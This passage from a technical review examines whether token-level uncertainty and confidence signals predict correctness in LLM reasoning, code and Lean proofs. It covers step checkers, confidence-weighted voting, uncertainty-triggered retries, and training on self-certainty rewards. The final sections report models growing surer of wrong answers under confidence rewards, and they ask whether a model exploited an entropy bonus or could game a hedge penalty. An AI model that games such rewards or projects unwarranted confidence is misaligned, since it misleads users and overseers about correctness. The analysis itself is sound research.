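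In symbols, score(k) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(k), where N is the number of samples and pᵢ(k) is the probability that step k follows from the statements kept in sample i.

Suppose step A has a probability of 0.5. Step B has a probability of 0.9 if A is among the premises and 0.1 if it is not. About half of the samples keep A, so B's score is about 0.5. A checker that treated every earlier step as correct would give B a score of 0.9.

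The "guarantees" in the paper's title cover only sampling error. With ten steps and 265 samples per step, there is a 90 percent chance that all the scores are within 0.1 of their exact values. But these exact values are averages of the language model's own estimates, which may be wrong about what follows from what.

The table compares ARES with three simpler checks, all using GPT-4o-mini. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

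| Benchmark | ARES | Each step from all earlier ones | Each step from the question only | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mostly mathematics) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench (long model traces) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (recipes) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

ARES has a large advantage on ClaimTrees, where the researchers removed one rule from the question so that every step after the rule's first use was unsound. It kept a macro-F1 of at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.30 and 0.40. On the two benchmarks with more natural reasoning, its lead over the best simpler check was small or absent. You et al. point out that errors spread less in these benchmarks and that the labels don't always mark the steps affected by those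 errors.

The accuracy of ARES also depends on the model that makes the estimates. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES was the best method only on ClaimTrees, and its macro-F1 on DeltaBench was 0.50. The paper counts ARES as top in five of eight settings, but in one of these it scored 0.640, slightly below the 0.643 from judging the whole chain at once.

In the pencil problem described earlier, if a check of this kind rejected "4 × 12 = 49", it should also reject "49 × 2 = 98", unlike a token-level score.

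### Uncertainty in formal code

A model can also write its reasoning in a formal language, so that a program can carry out the deduction exactly. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had five models translate questions into SMT-LIB, a standard language for logical constraints. The solver Z3 then computed the answers. Z3 made no errors in the deduction, but the models could still translate a question incorrectly.

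The formal route's effect on accuracy varied widely. On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles that state all their premises, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's accuracy from 40.6 to 75.4 percent. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in more natural language, it lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 94.5 to 50.0 percent.

Token entropy poorly predicted which translations would give wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V3, the only model in the study with available token probabilities, its AUROC was 0.59 on StrategyQA (questions that require general knowledge), 0.56 on ProntoQA, 0.52 on ProofWriter and 0.70 on FOLIO. Perplexity did slightly better on the first three and worse on FOLIO.

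Ganguly and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty over the structure of the code instead. A grammar defines a formal language by rules that state how each kind of element can expand into smaller ones. The model writes many programs for the same question, and a parser records which rules they use. The probability of a rule is its share of all expansions of that kind of element. The score, grammar entropy, is then

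H(G) = Σ π(A) H(A), where H(A) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r).

Here π(A) is the frequency of element A, and p(r) is the probability of rule r among the rules that expand A. If an element expands in one way 8 times and in another way twice, its entropy is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

This entropy differs from disagreement about meaning. It can be high even if all the programs are identical, because a single program can use several rules for the same kind of element. It also gives the same score to "(mathematics or physics) and hard work" and "mathematics or (physics and hard work)", which use the same constructions the same number of times, although a solver may draw different conclusions from them.

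The table shows how well grammar entropy predicted wrong answers, compared with agreement among the answers that the solver computed from repeated translations.

| Dataset and model | Grammar entropy, AUROC | Agreement, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, o3-mini | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| ProofWriter, o3-mini | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| ProofWriter, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.54 | 0.74 |

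Grammar entropy can be compared directly with token entropy only for DeepSeek-V3 on StrategyQA, where it was clearly better (0.71 against 0.59). The 0.93 probably depends on a single wrong answer, because the AUROCs of the grammar measures for that model and dataset are all multiples of 1/186. One wrong answer and 93 right ones would produce this pattern, with a tie counting as half a pair.

The paper also tests about 25 measures, and none has an AUROC below 0.5 on any of the four combinations. Some of the weaker measures should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, so the researchers may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the results, which a user with no labelled answers could not do.

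### How small errors compound

One wrong number can make a derivation fail, so a high average accuracy over its tokens may mean little. In *SCOPE*, for example, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a model with 135 million parameters to write proofs in elementary discrete mathematics for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. The model predicted 96.4 percent of the tokens correctly on held-out examples, but Lean accepted none of its proofs on a test of 218 problems.

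If a proof contains k numbers that all have to be right, and the model writes each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a valid proof = pᵏ.

On a separate set of 20 problems, the model wrote about 79 percent of the numbers correctly, and the proofs contained 14.9 numbers on average. The formula gives 0.79^14.9, or about 3 percent. Lean accepted one of the 20 proofs, which is consistent with this estimate, but the sample is too small to confirm it. Most of the 218 test problems were harder for the model. In the largest group, it wrote only 9 percent of the numbers correctly.

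| Chance that each number is right | Valid proofs with 15 numbers | Valid proofs with 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 3% | almost none |
| 95% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 86% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Zhou and Li also tested the formula by randomly changing numbers in 2,617 reference proofs. Lean accepted 55.8 percent of the altered proofs, slightly above the predicted 53.0 percent, because some numbers could change without invalidating the proof. But they changed each number independently, so the test confirms only that most of the numbers matter. A real model's errors may cluster, in which case Lean would accept more proofs than the formula predicts.

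Errors compound over a derivation, which is a reason not to average its token probabilities. The sum of log-probabilities reflects this compounding, but it helps only if the model's probabilities are low where it makes mistakes.

In a later version of the system, the model was often confident in its mistakes. It chose only which operation to apply next, while a program did the arithmetic and wrote the Lean text. Lean accepted 117 of the 218 proofs and rejected the other 101. In every rejected proof, the first mistake was the choice of the last operation, and in 55 of them the model gave that wrong choice a probability of at least 0.9. The right choice usually depended on the latest intermediate result, which was missing from the model's input. Adding it raised the number of accepted proofs to 191.

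### Running the code

Programs can be tested by running them, so they allow the most direct comparison between token scores and a check of the output. Bouchard and colleagues counted a Python or Java program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, and an SQL query as correct if it returned the same result as a reference query. The table shows the range of AUROC across five models.

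| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean token probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Entropy at the most uncertain token | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Functional entropy, 11 solutions | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

Token scores help predict whether code works, but they are far less informative than tests. For Python, the geometric mean had its lowest value, 0.58, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the most accurate model. For SQL, the results were close to guessing for two of the models. The researchers suggest that SQL's rigid syntax makes tokens easy to predict whether or not the query is right.

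They recommend running tests when good ones are available, and using uncertainty scores where execution is impractical, for example because a query would need access to a private database. Tests can also miss errors. A program that always answers "prime" for n² + n + 41 passes every test from n = 0 to n = 39 but is wrong at n = 40. If a model writes both the program and its tests, the tests may omit the same cases the model overlooked when writing the program.

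### What Lean certifies

Lean avoids this gap because a proof has to cover every case in its statement, but someone has to write that statement. Suppose the original claim is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and a model translates it as "for every n below 40". Lean would correctly accept a proof that checks those forty cases, even though the original claim is false. A translation can also add contradictory assumptions, from which any statement can be proved.

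*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to catch such errors. One model solves a problem in ordinary language, a second translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, and a third judges whether the statement matches the original. Another model writes the formal proof only after that check. A wrapper around Lean rejects proofs that change the statement, add axioms or leave steps unproved.

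If Lean rejects a proof, the judge decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was wrong. A coding error can make Lean reject a sound argument, so a rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance. In one problem from the AIME competition, the first solution contained π⁷ instead of π⁶. After the proof failed, the problem went back to the solver, which corrected the exponent.

The researchers call the result a "soft certificate". Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a language model judges whether that statement matches the problem. Checking this match is a much smaller task than checking a whole derivation, and a person who reads Lean can do it too.

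The system produced accepted proofs for all 93 problems in three recent competition sets. It also proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO with a 7-billion-parameter model as the solver. Formal proof has advanced quickly. *The Open Proof Corpus* reported that the best formal model of its time solved fewer than 19 percent of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83 percent of a subset in ordinary language. Leang and colleagues cite a formal result of 70 percent on the same benchmark.

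Lean accepted the IMO proofs without using token probabilities, hedges or the amount of algebra. However, it checked only the formal proofs. The solutions in ordinary language served as plans for those proofs, and they may still skip steps that the Lean versions fill in.

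## What happens when the signals are used to select, stop or train reasoning?

A signal that can't show whether a single solution is right may still help choose among several solutions to the same question. It is less reliable when used to trigger corrections, and training a model to raise the signal can leave it unrelated to correctness. The experiments in this section measure final answers or, for code, test results, so they give little evidence about individual steps.

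### Choosing between traces and judging one

Suppose a model writes two traces for each of two questions. On the easy question, the right trace has a confidence of 17 and the wrong one has 15. On the hard question, the right trace has 12 and the wrong one has 10. Choosing the more confident trace gives the right answer both times. But a program that accepts every trace above 14 would accept the wrong answer to the easy question and reject the right answer to the hard one. The AUROC over all four traces is 0.75, even though the right trace ranks above the wrong one on each question.

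Comparing traces for the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which shifts the confidence of every trace. The signal can also be weaker, because confident traces only need to be right more often than the others. The most confident trace can still be wrong, for example when all the traces are wrong.

### Voting with confidence

Fu and colleagues use this kind of comparison to improve majority voting. Their procedure, DeepConf, works as follows:

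1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces for the question. A program scores each by its lowest group confidence, here the confidence of its weakest 2,048-token window.
2. The program sets a threshold from these scores. The strict version, DeepConf-low, uses the level that only the top 10 percent of warm-up traces reach. DeepConf-high uses the level that the top 90 percent reach.
3. Traces that pass the threshold vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the trace's confidence.
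4. If one answer has at least 95 percent of the total weight, the program returns it.
5. Otherwise, the model starts another trace. The program abandons it as soon as the latest window falls below the threshold. If the trace finishes, its answer joins the vote, and the program returns to step 4. The limit is 512 traces.

The weight of answer a is V(a) = Σ Cₜ, where Cₜ is the confidence of trace t and the sum covers the traces that give that answer. If three traces answer 12 with confidences of 10, 10 and 11, and two answer 15 with 16 and 17, then 15 wins the weighted vote by 33 to 31. Because 15 has only 52 percent of the total weight, the program would continue.

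The table compares plain majority voting over 512 traces with DeepConf-low. Each cell gives the two accuracies in percent, then the change in tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B | 86.7 → 92.5 (−78%) | 82.3 → 86.4 (−69%) | 93.3 → 93.3 (−70%) | 69.8 → 77.6 (−64%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.8 → 89.5 (−67%) | 80.1 → 80.2 (−53%) | 93.3 → 92.4 (−56%) | 63.4 → 64.5 (−44%) |
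| gpt-oss-120b | 96.7 → 97.0 (−80%) | 97.1 → 97.9 (−85%) | 83.8 → 83.4 (−73%) | 92.8 → 92.0 (−76%) |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve cases and fell slightly in three. DeepConf-high used 19 to 59 percent fewer tokens and changed accuracy by less than two points either way.

Much of DeepConf's token saving comes from stopping once the answers agree. For Qwen3 32B on AIME 2024, majority voting took 200 million tokens. DeepConf-high took 194 million without the rule that stops at 95 percent agreement and 88 million with it. For DeepConf-low, the figures were 140 million and 66 million. Plain voting always used all 512 traces, so a similar stopping rule would probably have saved many tokens without any confidence scores.

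Filtering traces affects accuracy more than weighting their votes. Across 23 model-benchmark pairs, majority voting averaged 83.0 percent, and weighting every vote by mean confidence gave the same figure. Keeping only the 10 percent of traces that ranked highest on lowest group confidence gave 84.4 percent, and ranking them by confidence in the last tenth of the trace gave 84.6 percent. Ranking them by confidence in the first tenth gave 81.9 percent, worse than not filtering.

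That last result may be consistent with the finding by Thoria and colleagues that the start of a trace often predicts failure about as well as the whole trace, because they compared traces for different questions. Early uncertainty may mostly reflect how hard the question is, which can't help to choose between traces for the same question.

### When stricter filtering hurts

Suppose 461 of 512 traces are right, but the 51 wrong ones are the most confident. Majority voting over all the traces returns the right answer by a wide margin. Keeping only the most confident 10 percent leaves just the wrong traces, so the vote is unanimous for a wrong answer.

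Keeping only the most confident reasoning traces can lower accuracy. In 20 pairings of model and competition, keeping the top 10 percent of traces ranked by lowest group confidence improved accuracy in 12 and reduced it in eight, by up to 4.7 points. Losses can be larger with other confidence scores. Strict filtering by mean confidence lowered gpt-oss-120b from 92.9 to 80.3 percent on HMMT 2025, and Qwen3 8B from 82.6 to 74.0 percent on AIME 2025. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confidence concentrating on a wrong answer, and they recommend keeping 90 percent of traces when stability matters most.

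Each competition has only 30 problems, so the fall on HMMT is about four problems, and the largest gain from strict filtering, 9.4 points, is about three. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 64 times, but they drew the traces from the same pool for the same problems. The repetitions therefore don't show how the method would do on other problems.

### Correcting code when the model is uncertain

A program can also use uncertainty to decide when a model should try again. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tests this on programming problems with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. After the model writes a solution, a trained probe estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the model samples a new solution, up to five attempts in all. For comparison, another version ignores the probe and retries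 until the code passes its tests.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BigCodeBench | 27.1% | 23.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, BigCodeBench | 29.7% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
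| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18.1% | 23.9% | 38.1% |

Having the model retry when it was uncertain lowered accuracy in five of six cases, but the losses were small. HumanEval had only 31 test problems here, and two of the drops there were one problem each. The drops on BigCodeBench were five or six tasks each out of 155. These results are good evidence that retrying didn't help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

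The last column isn't a fair comparison, because the same tests seem to determine both when to stop and whether the solution counts as correct. Stopping this way can hardly lower accuracy, but the gains show that the models could often solve a problem within five attempts with a reliable signal for when to stop.

Retrying the solutions that a weak signal flags can easily do more harm than good. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and the signal flags 60 percent of the wrong ones and 40 percent of the right ones, which is 24 of each. If a new attempt fixes one in eight of the wrong solutions and breaks one in four of the right ones, retrying fixes three solutions and breaks six. Retrying helps only if the flagged solutions are more likely to improve than to get worse, and a correlation between the signal and errors doesn't guarantee that.

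On HumanEval, retrying when the model was uncertain also took more than four times as long as a single attempt, and for every model it took longer than retrying until the tests passed.

### Confidence as a reward

In the methods so far, the model stays the same. Training changes the model so that its future solutions score higher. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, propose a method named Intuitor that uses self-certainty as the only reward, with no reference answers. It keeps the rest of GRPO, the common reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier:

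1. The model writes seven solutions to a question.
2. A program computes the self-certainty of each solution, uᵢ.
3. It converts these into advantages, which compare each solution with the rest of its group: advantage(i) = (uᵢ − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u).
4. Training makes the tokens of solutions with positive advantages more probable and those of the others less probable, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

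Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared Intuitor with ordinary GRPO, which rewards correct answers.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty worked nearly as well as training with correct answers in mathematics, and better on code. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K. Before training it often produced repetitive text, so it probably could already do much of the mathematics and mainly learned to write a coherent answer.

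### Growing surer of a wrong answer

The reward doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it can also strengthen a mistake. Suppose a model answers a question with one token and gives the wrong answer B a probability of 0.6, the right answer A 0.3, and another wrong answer, C, 0.1. It writes ten solutions in exactly these proportions. The table compares two rewards, the log-probability of the answer and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

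| Answer | Solutions | Log-probability | Advantage, rewarding log-probability | Advantage, rewarding correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong) | 6 | −0.51 | +0.69 | −0.65 |
| A (right) | 3 | −1.20 | −0.54 | +1.53 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | −2.30 | −2.50 | −0.65 |

Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, with probability 0.30 and two wrong answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.10. Training that rewards the model for the log-probability of its answers makes B more likely and A less likely. If the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, the average reward rises from −0.90 to −0.38, while the chance of a right answer falls from 30 to 8 percent. If A had started at 0.60 and B at 0.30, the same training would have made right answers more likely.

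He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that this holds for all rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. Their analysis shows that such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps where the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails where it doesn't. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on the original model rather than the details of the method. They still find these rewards useful for training on small, specialised datasets, where the collapse didn't occur.

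### Does accuracy keep rising?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tracked accuracy over 80 training steps with three rewards: self-certainty, low mean entropy and high mean log-probability. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three lower the model's entropy. The table shows some of their results on MATH500.

| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
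|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | low entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

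Some runs did not show the fall below starting performance that the paper's abstract describes. Qwen3 4B gained about 20 points with the entropy reward, and the mathematics model was still improving at step 80. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong knowledge of the subject protects a model from overconfidence, which would fit He and colleagues' account.

The early gains may have little to do with reasoning. At the start, Qwen2.5 3B gave 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 didn't count because they were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it gave 289 right answers, but its score rose because only one was in the wrong format. After 40 steps it gave 261, so its mathematics had become worse. (The paper's totals for step 40 are reversed, which makes the decline look larger.) Responses were also limited to 3,072 tokens, so a model could score higher just by finishing sooner.

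In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme divergence between confidence and correctness. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with the Intuitor reward. Between steps 30 and 80, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4 percent to zero, but the reward did not reveal this because mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5.

In one example, the model has to list the divisors of 284. It works out that 284/2 is 142, then repeatedly lists and verifies the divisors without including 142. The self-certainty of its response was 93.7 at the best checkpoint and 101.6 at the last one.

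Lu and colleagues propose a stricter use of the same signal. They sort each solution's tokens from most to least certain and average the self-certainty in each of ten windows. A solution beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Solutions that are too short, and groups in which every reward is the same, don't affect training.

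This raised Qwen3 1.7B's average accuracy across 12 benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.3 percent by the end of training. Intuitor's best checkpoint reached 43.5 percent, but finding that checkpoint required labelled problems. Randomly discarding 40 percent of the solutions while keeping Intuitor's reward didn't prevent the collapse, and accuracy ended at 15 percent. The stricter method delays or limits the separation, but it doesn't check answers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.1 to 83.6 percent.

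### Rewarding falls in entropy

Another option is to reward confidence only when the answer is correct. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, observed that entropy tends to fall more sharply in correct traces, and they reward these falls:

rₜ = max( Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0 )

score = Σ rₜ / log(T + 1), where Hₜ is the entropy at position t and T is the length of the trace.

The reward for a correct answer is 1 + 0.3 × score, up to a maximum of 1.5. The reward for a wrong answer is 0.1, whatever its entropy. If four tokens have entropies of 1.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the falls in entropy add up to 1.78 after the deduction, the score is 1.11 and the reward for a correct answer is 1.33. High entropy is not penalized, so the model can still explore. A second phase of training rewards correct solutions that are shorter than others to the same question.

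On a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 68.4 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 64.2 percent for ordinary GRPO, and responses were a quarter shorter. The 68.4 percent comes from the best of four runs; the average across all four was 66.1 percent. Three larger models gained two to three points over GRPO.

It is unclear how much the entropy bonus contributed. After the first phase, traces on GSM8K had about 1,600 tokens and falls in entropy totalling 281 nats. The published formula gives such a trace a score of 38 and a bonus of 11, but the bonus is capped at 0.5. If the program used these settings, nearly every correct solution earned the same reward of 1.5, so the bonus couldn't favour one over another.

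Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to raise its entropy just to lower it again. They report that the ratio of total rises to total falls stayed near 1, but it would in any long trace, because rises and falls can differ only by the gap between the first and last entropy. They also counted how often entropy changed direction, which fell from 1,013 to 610 times per trace. Traces became shorter too, so the rate per token hardly changed. Neither result shows whether the model exploited the reward.

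This method gives the bonus only when the answer is correct, so it can't reward the growing certainty about B in the example above. It can still reward a correct answer reached through invalid steps.

### Rewarding style

A reward that penalised hedges or favoured equations would probably have a similar weakness. This is an inference from how such rewards work, and the evidence below is indirect. A model could raise its score by deleting "I think" or by writing "forty squared" as "40²", without changing any step of the argument. The false proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime has no hedges, so it would score better than the hedged disproof under a hedge penalty.

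Rewarding a model's confidence can change its wording. Zhang and colleagues counted 14 words, including "wait", "but", "perhaps" and "might", during training that rewarded self-certainty. In Qwen3 1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034. The researchers attribute the later loss of accuracy to this decline. But the same training caused both changes, so using fewer of these words may not be what lowered accuracy.

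Three of their examples show that the new style is a poor sign of whether an answer is correct. In each, Qwen3 1.7B has to find the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by x² − 1. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept questioning the sign and the format until it ran out of tokens. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it derived the same remainder in a series of equations with almost no words and no hedges. After 80 steps it wrote in the same style, but added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x incorrectly and got −5x instead of −13x.

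Penalising hedges could also remove useful behaviour. When researchers blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the experiment described earlier, accuracy fell in two of three models. A penalty during training might lower accuracy too, or the model might learn to check its work without using such words.

Either way, hedges would become less useful to a reader. If training removed nine in ten hedges from the answers that Sadi and colleagues studied, whether the answers were right or wrong, a hedge would still multiply the odds of an error by about 2.2. But the share of wrong answers without a hedge would rise from about 75 to more than 97 percent.
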